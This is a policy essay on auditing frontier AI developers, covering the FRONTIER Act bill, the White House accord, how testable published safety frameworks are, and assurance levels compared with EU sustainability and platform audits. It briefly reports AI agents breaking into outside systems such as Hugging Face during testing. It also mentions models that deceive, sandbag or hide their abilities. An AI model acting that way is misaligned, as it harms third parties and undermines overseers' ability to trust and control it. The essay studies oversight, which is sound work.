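The most developed federal proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026 as H.R. 9925. It had five original cosponsors, including the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan. According to the sponsors' summary, as reported in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the bill would replace a patchwork of state rules with uniform national standards. A discussion draft had circulated in June, and *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) traces the bill to a broader package called the Great American AI Act.

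The bill uses the same 10²⁶ threshold for models as Illinois but sorts companies by spending as well as revenue, measured over the previous 36 months. A *large* developer has more than $50 million in revenue and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A *very large* one has more than $5 billion in revenue and has spent at least $10 billion.

A young company with $100 million in annual revenue that has spent $2 billion on training models in three years would be exempt from the Illinois audit but subject to the federal one. Spending is a better proxy than revenue for the capability of a company's models. But the federal audit applies only to companies that meet both the spending and revenue conditions, so a laboratory with billions in funding and no product would be exempt from both audits.

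Every large developer would have to hire an independent auditor within a year of the law's enactment, and annually after that, to check whether the developer complied with its own framework. This audit would be narrower than the one in Illinois, which also covers the statutory duties around the framework. Very large developers would also face an adequacy assessment by an independent verification organization (IVO), a private body licensed by the Commerce Department.

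The bill would also address a weakness in SB 53 and the Illinois Act, which let developers decide how much to promise in their frameworks. Within 180 days of enactment, a new under secretary of commerce for AI security would have to issue minimum requirements for frameworks, and then review them every year. Developers would still write their own frameworks, so their promises would vary. But if the minimum requirements were demanding, a company could no longer make its audit easy by promising almost nothing.

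One clause could narrow the law over time by letting the under secretary raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending. Under the bill, only Congress could lower them. The factors to consider include advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency. Better algorithms let developers build an equally dangerous model with less computing power, which would ordinarily be a reason to lower the compute threshold.

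Federal legislation looks unlikely to pass soon. Duball reported in September that Congress was at an impasse and that Trump still opposed federal legislation. House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that technological change had made an earlier House task force's proposals obsolete and that consensus was hard to reach. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

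If a similar bill did pass without overriding state law, it would have a fair chance of meeting the Illinois test for an equivalent federal regime. The bill's definition of a critical safety incident is broader, for example, because it covers the theft of model weights even without the resulting death or injury that Illinois law requires.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and six executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed a short document titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", also known as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signing followed disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI that their models had got into outside systems during testing (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

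The accord has four "layers of controls and audits" (Webindia123, *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence*, 2026). Each company is to run internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, particularly around cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and make sure the models do not hack into systems. An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix any problems. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" then assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended". An independent committee of the board oversees all of this and receives the reports.

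The arrangement closely resembles how banks and public companies organise internal control, internal audit, external audit and an audit committee, but it leaves out much of what makes the external audit useful to outsiders. The benchmark is whatever the company intended its controls to do. The reports go to the board committee, and none of the four layers provides for sending them to the government or publishing them. Because of the words "or evaluator", a company could also meet the promise by hiring a firm that tests models, without anyone examining how the company is run.

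Nothing in the accord enforces it. Trump called it "morally binding", and Duball also quotes him doubting that outsiders could get into the models at all because "they're very complex". According to NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), the companies were already doing some of what they promised, or had promised it before. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, questioned relying so heavily on self-policing when the consequences of hacking incidents will grow as models improve. His colleague Shri Narayanan was more favourable and saw the accord as an attempt to leave room for innovation in safety as well as capability.

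The document says it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only a start, while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety. For now, the accord's main legal effect may be indirect. The Federal Trade Commission can treat a broken public promise as a deceptive business practice, so a company that announced an audit and never commissioned one would take some legal risk.

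The September text had no dates. The companies agreed on deadlines at a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December. Semafor, which first reported the agreement, described it as nonbinding, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The companies also "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet by that date to review compliance, according to the White House statement in a Reuters report that The Jerusalem Post carried as *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

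Each company's deadline for hiring an auditor falls a month before its deadline for having the standards that the auditor will test against. A careful auditor would hesitate to accept the work before suitable criteria exist. It might agree to help develop the standards, but would then be checking its own work. As Stan points out, no deadline applies to finishing an audit, so a company could sign a contract in December and keep its commitment without ever receiving the auditor's conclusion.

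| Measure and status | Who is audited | Against what | How often | Who sees the report | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in compute, plus some fine-tuned models | The bill's safety duties, including reasonable care | Yearly from 2026 | The public, with redactions; the attorney general, in full on request | Up to 10% of compute cost, then 30%, if a violation causes harm or an imminent threat |
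| California SB 53 (in force) | Nobody | No audit | Never | No report | Up to $1 million for breaking the law's other duties |
| New York RAISE Act (in force from 2027) | Nobody | No audit | Never | No report | Up to $1 million, then $3 million, for breaking the law's other duties |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Models with systemic risk, by outside evaluators | Tests of the model's risks, not the company's conduct | For new models, with exceptions | The EU's AI Office | Fines under the AI Act of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
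| Illinois Act (audits from 2028) | Developers with a model above 10²⁶ operations and revenue above $500 million | Their own frameworks and the Act's disclosure rules | Yearly, with no date for finishing | The public and state officials, with redactions | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Developers with revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion over 36 months | Their own frameworks, which must meet federal minimums | Yearly, starting within a year of enactment | State attorneys general can opt in to receive certain reports | For very large developers, corrective action prescribed by an IVO, which can lose its own licence |
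| White House accord (voluntary) | The six signatories | Whether controls work as the company intended | Auditor hired by 31 December 2026, with no date for finishing | A committee of the company's board | None |

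## Turning published promises into things an auditor can test

Illinois and the FRONTIER Act bill both make a developer's own framework the main benchmark for its audit. Most developers wrote their frameworks before any law required one, partly to explain their approach and partly to leave themselves room to change it. Many clauses contain nothing an auditor can check. Before testing starts, the auditor and the developer have to work out which promises are testable, what the unclear ones mean and which version of the text counts.

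### What makes criteria suitable

A framework can fail to meet any of the five requirements that ISAE 3000 sets for criteria. Criteria are *relevant* if they help the intended users make decisions. A promise to train staff in information security is easy to check, but a regulator worried about biological weapons learns little from the result. Criteria are *complete* if they leave out nothing that could reasonably affect those decisions, so a framework that ignored the theft of model weights would be incomplete even if the rest of it were precise.

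*Neutral* criteria are free from bias. Thresholds tied to competitors' releases are a problem here, because a company could do better against its own framework after a rival acted recklessly. *Understandable* criteria lead to conclusions that readers can follow. Google DeepMind ties its thresholds to "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining the phrase, so a reader could not tell what an auditor had confirmed.

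Frameworks have most trouble with *reliability*, the requirement that different practitioners reach consistent results. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, found that most developers use vague thresholds such as "meaningful uplift" without saying how much uplift is meaningful. Uplift is the extra help a model gives someone compared with what they could do without it. If novices complete 30% of a laboratory protocol with a search engine and 40% with the model, two auditors could both read the framework correctly and still disagree about whether a gain of ten percentage points is meaningful.

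The auditor must judge whether the criteria are suitable before accepting the work. If some later turn out to be unsuitable, the IAASB requires the auditor to consider withdrawing, and an auditor who continues cannot give a clean conclusion. In a voluntary audit, the developer and the auditor can avoid this problem by leaving vague clauses out of the scope. They have less freedom in Illinois, where the Act sets the scope.

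### Sorting the clauses

The six clauses below come from the versions that Stelling and colleagues assessed in 2025. Developers revise these documents often, so some wording may have changed.

| Developer | Clause | Can an auditor test it? | Evidence or agreement needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi | It will have "annual external audits to verify compliance with the Framework" | As written | A signed report for each year |
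| Amazon | Evaluators will report to senior leaders "any evaluation that exceeds the Critical Capability Threshold" | As written | Results above the threshold, matched to dated reports |
| OpenAI | It will "halt further development" at the Critical threshold | Once both sides agree on a term | What counts as development, and when the halt starts and ends |
| Meta | Its threshold applies if a model "would uniquely enable execution of a threat scenario" | Once both sides agree on a term | Which other tools to compare the model with, and on what date |
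| Google DeepMind | Safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary by post-market monitoring" | No | None, because a company that never updated one would also comply |
| xAI | It "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if risks are "material and unjustifiable" | No | None, because "may" allows the company to do nothing |

Even the testable clauses have limits. Amazon's evaluators do not have to report results they record as just below the threshold, so a careful auditor would also read those results.

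Events in the summer of 2026 showed how much can depend on the meaning of OpenAI's clause. In July, experimental OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that the models appeared to have already crossed the Critical threshold, at which OpenAI had pledged to pause development. In August, OpenAI said it had paused training for two weeks. Fortune (2026) called this the first time OpenAI had paused aspects of development over safety concerns. OpenAI attributed the Critical risk to Astra, which it said had no part in the attack.

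An auditor could not tell from the words "halt further development" whether OpenAI had kept its promise. If the duty to halt began when the evidence first pointed to Critical capability, OpenAI may have halted late. If it began when OpenAI itself concluded that Astra met the threshold, OpenAI may have halted early, since it announced that conclusion only on 1 September. The auditor would also need to know whether "development" covers every model at that level or just the one under review, and whether two weeks was long enough to put the required safeguards in place. OpenAI and the auditor could settle these questions in a page of definitions, but they would have to write it before anyone knew which reading favoured the company.

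A clause elsewhere in a framework can also weaken a testable promise. OpenAI's framework states that "Leadership is responsible for all final decisions, including accepting residual risks." If the company's leaders can accept any remaining risk, an auditor can check that they made and recorded a decision, but will have trouble showing that it violated the framework.

### Rewriting an untestable clause

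Google DeepMind's clause concerns safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. An auditor could test a version like this one, in which all the figures are only illustrations:

> By the last day of each quarter, the head of frontier safety reviews the safety case for every released model above a critical capability level. If outside testers get past the misuse safeguards in more than 2% of a fixed set of 500 attempts, the head updates the safety case within 30 days of the result. The head signs a log of each review and update, with the test results and the reasons for the decision.

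The rewritten clause specifies an action (reviewing and updating), an owner, a threshold, two deadlines and a record. The auditor would start by comparing the company's list of released models with public release announcements, because a model missing from the list would never be reviewed. If two models stay above the critical level for a full year, the auditor should find eight signed reviews. The auditor would then recount the successful attacks from the raw test data.

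If the testers got through in 14 of 500 attempts on 3 March, the rate was 2.8%, above the 2% limit, so the update was due by 2 April. An update signed on 20 April was 18 days late. Two auditors should agree on that, even if they disagree about whether the delay was a material deviation. Neither has to decide whether 2% was the right limit, which is a question for an adequacy assessment.

Precise promises can cause problems, though. Engineers may train the safeguard against the fixed set of attempts until it passes, while attackers try something else. To address this, the developer could have the testers replace part of the set each quarter. A company may also face a situation that the clause did not foresee, where following it would waste time or even increase the risk. The developer could let the clause's owner depart from it after recording the reason and telling a board committee, and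 the auditor could still check every departure.

### How published frameworks score

Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI scored the frameworks of twelve companies. They took 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power and grouped them into four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. They scored each criterion from 0% (not mentioned) to 100% (exemplary), giving firm commitments higher scores than phrases like "we may consider". Two researchers divided the initial scoring, and two more checked it for consistency.

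The median overall score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%. A company that copied the best existing clause for every criterion would score 54%, which suggests that many low scores reflect what companies chose to write rather than what is possible.

Two of the criteria were about auditing. The table shows the eight companies for which the researchers reported a score on external audit.

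| Developer | Overall score | Internal audit | External audit | Outside checks in the framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 25% | 75% | A compliance review about once a year |
| OpenAI | 33% | 0% | 50% | Checks of security controls and stress tests of safeguards |
| G42 | 24% | 25% | 90% | A yearly audit of compliance with the framework |
| Meta | 21% | 0% | 10% | Possible use of outside experts |
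| Google DeepMind | 20% | 10% | 10% | Possible use of outside experts |
| Microsoft | 18% | 50% | 10% | A remark on the value of outside review |
| xAI | 16% | 10% | 10% | Possible access for outside reviewers |
| Cohere | 8% | 0% | 25% | Attempts by outsiders to break into its systems, and red-teaming |

Of the twelve companies, only G42 and Anthropic firmly promised an outside review of whether they followed their frameworks. Anthropic limited its review to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so the reviewer would check whether the company took the required steps but not whether those steps worked. None of the twelve promised to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference, which matters a good deal if the developer pays for the work.

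An auditor will probably find it easier to check how a company protects its model weights than how it stops customers from misusing the model. No company scored above 10% for setting a numerical standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum rate of successful attacks. The blog ailabwatch similarly argued, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, that OpenAI's document "isn't much of a commitment" because the company did not say how sure it had to be that a safeguard worked. Security clauses are more precise, and the best set, Amazon's, named particular encryption standards.

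The overall scores are a poor measure of how testable a framework is. A company that made only three exact promises would score close to zero, although an auditor could check all three. The researchers also graded only what companies had published, so they could not detect good practices that a company kept private or promises that it ignored. Some of the grading is subjective, and SaferAI helped G42 write its framework, so G42's top score on audits should be treated with some caution. The researchers disclosed SaferAI's help and published their reasoning for all 780 individual scores, so others can check them.

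Stelling and colleagues conclude that current frameworks are better suited to helping companies refine their own practices than to holding them accountable. A company that is still learning how to measure a risk has good reason to write "as appropriate" in its framework, but auditors in Illinois will still have to test these frameworks.

### Auditing a text that changes

A developer can also revise its framework and then ask the auditor to apply the new text. Two companies revised their frameworks while Stelling and colleagues were scoring them, and both weakened some commitments without clearly explaining why.

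xAI's February 2025 draft committed the company to having outside red teams test its safeguards, and used "would" to describe its plans. The final version, published that August, mostly used "may" and dropped specific capability thresholds and the commitment to outside testing. The company's Grok 4 model, released in July, had already exceeded the draft's thresholds for hacking ability.

Google DeepMind's revision removed a number that an auditor could have used. Version 2.0 set a threshold for models that speed up AI research and gave doubling the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example. Version 3.0 refers only to acceleration "from historical rates". Version 2.0 also named the internal councils that would review decisions, so an auditor could have asked for a particular council's minutes. Version 3.0 mentions only an "appropriate governance function".

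OpenAI has revised its rules close to a release more than once. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is dated 15 April, right before the company released its o3 model, as thezvi noted in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI had earlier said it would not release any model above "medium risk". Under the new version, it would consider releasing a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one. The rewrite that Axios reported in August 2026 began while Astra was awaiting release.

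A change to a company's safety framework just before a model's release doesn't show that the company made it to allow the release. Developers learn the most about what their frameworks lack when they apply them to a new model, so honest corrections would also tend to come at that point. Readers can tell the difference only if the company explains the change. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally and published detailed reasons, which Stelling and colleagues cite as proof that developers can be open about such changes.

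An auditor can deal with much of the problem of changing frameworks by judging each decision against the version in force on the day. If a developer released a model in March and revised its framework in April, the March release would have to meet the old rules. The auditor would need dated copies of every version and a record of who approved each one.

SB 53 allows developers 30 days to publish a changed framework. A company could adopt new rules on 1 June, release a model on 5 June and publish the rules on 30 June. For 25 days after the release, the public would be relying on a promise that the company considered obsolete. An auditor can make this visible by listing all three dates instead of mentioning only the new rules.

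When an American public company changes an accounting method and the effect is material, its financial auditor must point out the change in the audit report, even if the new method is acceptable. A safety auditor could likewise list each commitment the developer removed or weakened during the year, with the date and the nearest model release.

Like Anthropic, OpenAI (2026) now has a second framework, the Frontier Governance Framework, published in May to show how it meets California's law and the EU Code of Practice. OpenAI calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach and says that framework includes practices beyond what the law requires. OpenAI might therefore argue that the law does not oblige it to keep promises that appear only in the Preparedness Framework, so the auditor's contract should name the documents the audit covers.

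### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

About six weeks after SB 53 took effect, the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, made the first public allegation that a developer had broken the law by departing from its own framework. The allegation concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026. OpenAI treated the model as "High" for cybersecurity, a first for its launches, although it wrote that it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that threshold.

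OpenAI's framework requires extra safeguards for some high-risk models to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project argued that the "High" rating triggered this requirement and that OpenAI did not appear to have put the safeguards in place before the release (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

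OpenAI denied breaking the law. It said the safeguards were necessary only if high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said tests and expert judgment showed the model lacked that ability. But it also called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it had tried to clarify the intent in the safety report released with the model. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the wording did not look ambiguous to him.

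To resolve this, an auditor would need evidence beyond the company's own explanation of what it meant, such as notes from before the release showing that staff already read the clause as OpenAI now does, or earlier decisions in which they applied it that way. If neither existed, the auditor should probably treat the statement in the safety report as an amendment rather than a clarification.

Even on OpenAI's reading, the facts would be hard to test. The company has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relies on substitute tests. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model already led public benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. The framework did not specify how much evidence was enough to rule out autonomy, so an auditor would have no agreed standard for judging OpenAI's conclusion, but could confirm that the company ran its tests and followed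 its approval process.

The California attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation, but in November 2026 the state sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The attorney general's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the company of misleading the public about its safeguards and claims that it "failed to comply with its own internal policies". The complaint's caption cites the state's unfair competition and nuisance laws instead of SB 53. No court has ruled on these allegations yet. If they succeed, a state will be able to use developers' other assurances against them, as well as the text of their frameworks.

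### The incentive to promise less

Suppose one developer promises to test its misuse filter every week and runs 49 tests in a year, missing three weeks. Another promises to test "as appropriate" and runs four. An auditor would have three deviations to report for the first developer and none for the second. In Illinois, the first developer could also face a lawsuit for breaking its framework. A cautious lawyer would therefore advise it to copy the second developer's vaguer wording.

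The main argument against auditing companies on their own promises is that it encourages them to make vaguer ones. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, made a version of this argument about SB 53, which he said lets a company adopt "a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and change it as needed. There is little evidence that audits cause vagueness, because hardly any have taken place. xAI and Google DeepMind loosened their wording before California's governor signed SB 53, so competition, legal caution or second thoughts about the original rules may explain those changes better. But an audit with legal consequences would give companies one more reason to loosen their wording.

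One remedy is for the law to set minimum contents for safety disclosures, as the FRONTIER Act bill would. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, treats the required level of detail as a choice that California still has to make.

Some companies may not resist. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53, called in August 2026 for the law to go further. One expert told the magazine that stricter rules might also protect OpenAI's lead by creating an obstacle for competitors. Regulators could reduce that obstacle, and their own need for technical expertise, by regulating the form of a promise rather than its content. They could require each safeguard commitment to specify an owner, a trigger, a deadline and a record, but let the developer choose the numbers. A developer could still choose numbers that are easy to meet, but readers could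 see them and compare them with other companies' numbers.

Auditors could also report vagueness as a finding by listing every commitment in the framework and marking each as tested, tested under an agreed definition, or impossible to test. Readers would be much less impressed by a clean opinion on 12 commitments if they knew the auditor could not test the other 48. This approach fits the IAASB's rules on unsuitable criteria and needs no new law. However, the developer hires the auditor, and a firm that reports 48 of its client's promises as untestable may not be hired again. A regulator could reduce that pressure by requiring the list in every audit.

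Shared standards would leave both the company and its auditor less choice. Homewood and colleagues describe three ways to assess compliance. A reviewer can apply the framework as written, turn it into a list of specific controls and check each one, or turn it into a list of processes and grade how mature each is. They suggest applying the framework as written only for a minimal review, and using a detailed set of controls for the most thorough.

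Someone has to translate the published promises into controls an auditor can test, and either the developer or the auditor could deliberately get this wrong. A developer might translate "robust safeguards" into a control that it already passes. An auditor who wrote the controls would later be checking its own work. Auditors of online platforms in Europe have already had to invent benchmarks where the law gave none. The safest arrangement is probably for the developer to draft the controls, the board to approve them, and the auditor to judge before the year starts whether they are faithful to the public text.

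If several developers used the same list, a company could no longer pick the weakest reading of its own words, and readers could compare results. The 54% score for the best existing clauses suggests that such a list could begin with wording that companies have already published. But developers might write the standard themselves and settle on what the least careful of them already does.

Stelling and colleagues note that an auditor can also verify what a company does even if its public commitments are loose. A developer could publish a general framework, keep a detailed set of controls private and have the auditor test those controls. That would protect security details and reduce the temptation to write vaguely for legal reasons. As with redacted commitments, though, readers could not see the standard the auditor applied. The developer could largely avoid this problem by publishing the list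 of controls and redacting only the settings that would help an attacker.

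## Setting the level of assurance: lessons from sustainability reports and online platforms

Once a developer and its auditor agree on what each promise means, they also need to know how sure the auditor must be before signing. Legislators can set this level of assurance in law; otherwise, the developer and the auditor set it in their contract. Higher assurance costs more, takes longer and requires the developer to show outsiders more of its confidential work.

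A high level of assurance seems easy to justify on expected cost alone. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with a lot of uncertainty, that a light audit of a frontier developer might cost $300,000 and a more thorough one $1 million or more. If the thorough audit costs $700,000 extra, it pays for itself if it cuts the chance of a $1 billion disaster by 0.07 percentage points. But the developer would pay for the audit while the public received most of the benefit, and no auditor yet knows how to deliver a high level of assurance, whatever the budget.

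A mandate that starts with a low level of assurance can therefore stay there, and one that starts with a high level can lead auditors to claim more assurance than their work supports. The European Union has recently tried both approaches, requiring limited assurance for companies' sustainability reports and reasonable assurance for the largest online platforms.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues based their AI Assurance Levels (AALs) on what could still fool the auditor. At the two lower levels, auditors can catch mistakes and carelessness but would probably miss deliberate deception, which the two higher levels are meant to detect. As the levels rise, auditors also look at more of the company, because a conclusion about one model may provide little evidence about the others.

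At AAL-1, which provides limited assurance, auditors spend a few weeks to a few months on one AI system. They query several versions of the model, with its safety filters on and off, read a small number of internal documents and interview key staff. They can find dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out, basic failures in safeguards and obvious gaps between a company's policies and its paperwork. They take most of what the company tells them at face value. They would miss abilities that only a skilled tester can draw out, models the company did not mention, and staff who ignore the written procedure. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that some other professions would not call this an audit.

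An **AAL-2** audit, which provides moderate assurance, takes months and covers company practices as well as one or more systems. Auditors get partial access to the models' internals, unredacted safety cases, records of release decisions and interviews across several departments. They rerun a sample of the company's own tests, look for signs that a model is deliberately underperforming, and check that the model they examined is the one customers use. This lets them detect cherry-picked results and gaps between policy and practice in the areas they sample. They still assume that those areas are representative and that the company isn't actively deceiving them, so they would probably miss a secret training run.

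At AAL-3, the high-assurance level, a lead auditor stays for several years, with full access to the models and the authority to examine anything. Automated systems monitor the company continuously. Auditors also account for the company's computing power, since a large undisclosed training run should show up as missing capacity. They can rule out most concealment if the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent. Brundage and colleagues think a very sceptical outsider would still not rely on AAL-3 when the stakes are very high.

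AAL-4, the very high assurance level, uses methods that come partly from arms control and are meant to work even if a well-funded company is trying hard to cheat. Several independent teams make unannounced inspections, check tamper-evident logs and destroy samples of hardware to look for hidden modifications. Cheating should succeed only through evasion techniques the designers had never thought of or unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography. AAL-4 could be used to check an agreement between the United States and China on AI safety.

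The costs and dates below are the authors' estimates from January 2026.

| Level | Duration | Rough cost | Feasible when |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | $300,000–$600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2 | Months at least | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026, with investment in common methods and in protecting trade secrets |
| AAL-3 | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027, with significant investment |
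| AAL-4 | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027, with significant investment |

They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. That group could, for example, include any company that had, in the past year, produced a system within three months of the state of the art. Several of the authors work for organisations that test AI models, which could gain business from an audit requirement. But the authors also acknowledge that AAL-3 looks very difficult at best and that AAL-4 looked infeasible when they wrote.

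AAL-1 seems too weak for the audit that Illinois will require. The state wants to know whether a developer followed its own framework. An AAL-1 auditor cannot tell whether staff do what the documents describe, but an AAL-2 auditor can, at least for the areas sampled.

Reasonable assurance, as accountants use the term, may demand more than AAL-2. EU audit rules for online platforms, for example, require reasonable assurance and count intentional omissions as misstatements, while an AAL-2 auditor assumes that nobody is hiding anything. A law that held AI auditors to reasonable assurance would probably require a level between AAL-2 and AAL-3.

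### Sustainability reports: a low start and a cancelled rise

The EU's Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive (CSRD), adopted in 2022, requires companies to publish information such as their emissions and treatment of workers, and to have an independent practitioner check it. Lawmakers started with limited assurance and told the Commission to adopt standards for it by October 2026. The Commission was also to adopt standards for reasonable assurance, the higher level, by October 2028 if an assessment showed that this level was feasible.

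Audits of sustainability reports began before there were standards for them. According to Accountancy Europe (2026), which represents the accountancy profession, the first large companies reported in 2025 on their 2024 data. Practitioners relied on national rules and on interim guidelines from the CEAOB (2024), the committee of European audit regulators.

Meanwhile, the IAASB wrote an international standard, ISSA 5000, for both limited and reasonable assurance on sustainability information. It applies to reporting periods that begin on or after 15 December 2026, almost two years after the first EU reporting year ended.

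The EU has scaled back its sustainability reporting rules. The Commission proposed the cuts in February 2025, in a package known as the Omnibus, and lawmakers adopted the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2026/470* (2026) a year later. The directive limits mandatory reporting to companies with more than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million in turnover. It keeps limited assurance but postpones the standard for it to 1 July 2027. It also removes the duty to adopt reasonable assurance standards, "to avoid an increase in the costs of assurance".

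Reasonable assurance would have cost companies more. The CEAOB's guidelines quote the original directive's explanation that it takes significantly more work, because practitioners have to consider a company's internal controls and do substantive testing. The Omnibus keeps limited assurance in place for the largest companies, which lawmakers considered the most consequential and the most able to pay. But the move to reasonable assurance always depended on a later decision, and by the time that decision came near, companies were complaining about the cost of limited assurance.

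Companies also complained about the quality of assurance providers' work, and the new directive attributes part of the problem to the lack of common standards. It also requires the Commission to make the reporting rules clearer, partly so that providers do not inadvertently push companies to report unnecessary information or spend too much time deciding what is material. A practitioner who is unsure what the rules require can reduce the risk of criticism by asking for more information. AI auditors working under a vague framework could do the same, collecting hundreds of documents about training and governance while doing little to test the most important safeguard.

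The CSRD also left each member state to decide whether firms other than financial auditors could provide assurance. Accountants argue that they already have ethical rules, quality controls and regulators, and that sustainability figures have to agree with the accounts. Engineering and certification firms reply that accounting training does not cover how to measure emissions from a cement kiln. ISSA 5000 is designed for both accountants and non-accountants. The Omnibus made it easier for audit firms to enter the market, since they now need only one approved partner qualified in sustainability.

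California took a narrower approach in SB 253, a 2023 law that requires companies with more than $1 billion in revenue to report their greenhouse gas emissions. As enacted, it requires limited assurance from 2026 for emissions from a company's own operations and purchased energy, and reasonable assurance from 2030. Emissions from suppliers and customers, which are much harder to measure, would need only limited assurance, starting in 2030. Assurance providers need significant experience with emissions but do not have to be accountants.

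SB 253 has two advantages over the CSRD as a model for raising assurance gradually. Its move to reasonable assurance happens by default, so opponents must change the law to stop it, whereas the EU's would have happened only if the Commission acted. SB 253 also covers only emissions, for which companies already had a widely used accounting method, the Greenhouse Gas Protocol. AI safety frameworks have no such common method, so a fixed date for AI audits would be riskier.

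### Online platforms: a high start without agreed criteria

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) places extra duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as the spread of illegal content and harm to children. Under Article 37, they must also hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance with the Act.

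The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets out the detailed rules. Auditors must reach reasonable assurance on every duty from the first year. Each conclusion is "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", and the auditor also gives an overall opinion. Unlike Illinois, the EU requires each new audit period to begin where the last one ended, so that no months go unexamined.

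The first reports came out in late 2024. The results below come from KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026), except those for the third round, which come from Scott and Jahangir's *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (2026).

| Round | Services audited | Overall opinions | Conclusions on individual duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 19 | 16 negative, none fully positive | 72% positive, 17% positive with comments, 11% negative |
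| 2025 | 23 | 19 negative, 1 positive, 1 positive with comments, 2 without an opinion | 79% positive, 15% positive with comments, 6% negative |
| 2026 | Companies had not published all reports by 1 December | No total yet | No total yet |

The overall opinions look much worse than the individual conclusions because one failure is normally enough to make the overall opinion negative. A platform that sent some decision notices late could get the same overall result as one that ignored child safety. In 2025, the duty to notify people promptly of decisions and their options for appeal received the most negative conclusions, in 43% of reports. Because 19 of 23 services received the same negative overall opinion, readers can learn very little from it.

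Negative conclusions on individual duties almost halved between the first two rounds of DSA audits, which suggests that platforms fixed some problems. But KPMG's percentages appear to leave out duties on which the auditor reached no conclusion, and four of the services in the second round were new. Some results also depend on how auditors grouped the duties. Wikipedia, for example, had no negative conclusions in 2024 and the highest share in 2025. Its auditor gave one opinion for each article of the law, and KPMG counted that opinion for every duty in the article. KPMG also has an interest in the subject, since it audits TikTok under the DSA.

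Auditors had trouble working out what the Digital Services Act (DSA) required. KPMG reports that the duties to assess and reduce systemic risk were among those that most often received "positive with comments" conclusions. It attributes this to broad wording that readers interpret subjectively, and calls for more guidance. In *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, Holznagel (2025) found that the accounting firm EY, in its audit of Facebook, had copied the text of the law into the space for audit criteria and added Meta's own definitions where Meta had any. EY's contract excluded legal interpretation. Holznagel argues that an auditor who works this way checks whether a platform follows its own reading of the law.

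The DSA requires platforms to suspend users who "frequently" post clearly illegal content. Facebook's definition of "frequently" began at seven violations in a year, which led to a 24-hour block. Holznagel thought this surprisingly lenient. EY had some support from the Commission's rules, under which auditors should base their criteria on the platform's benchmarks. If a platform meets a benchmark that the auditor considers poor, the auditor should give a "positive with comments" conclusion, which still counts as compliance.

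When FTI Consulting audited X, it ran readability tests to judge whether the terms of service were clear and plain, and disclosed the standard it used. An auditor assessing an AI developer's claim of "robust safeguards" could similarly publish the failure rate it treated as acceptable, although it would then need to defend that figure.

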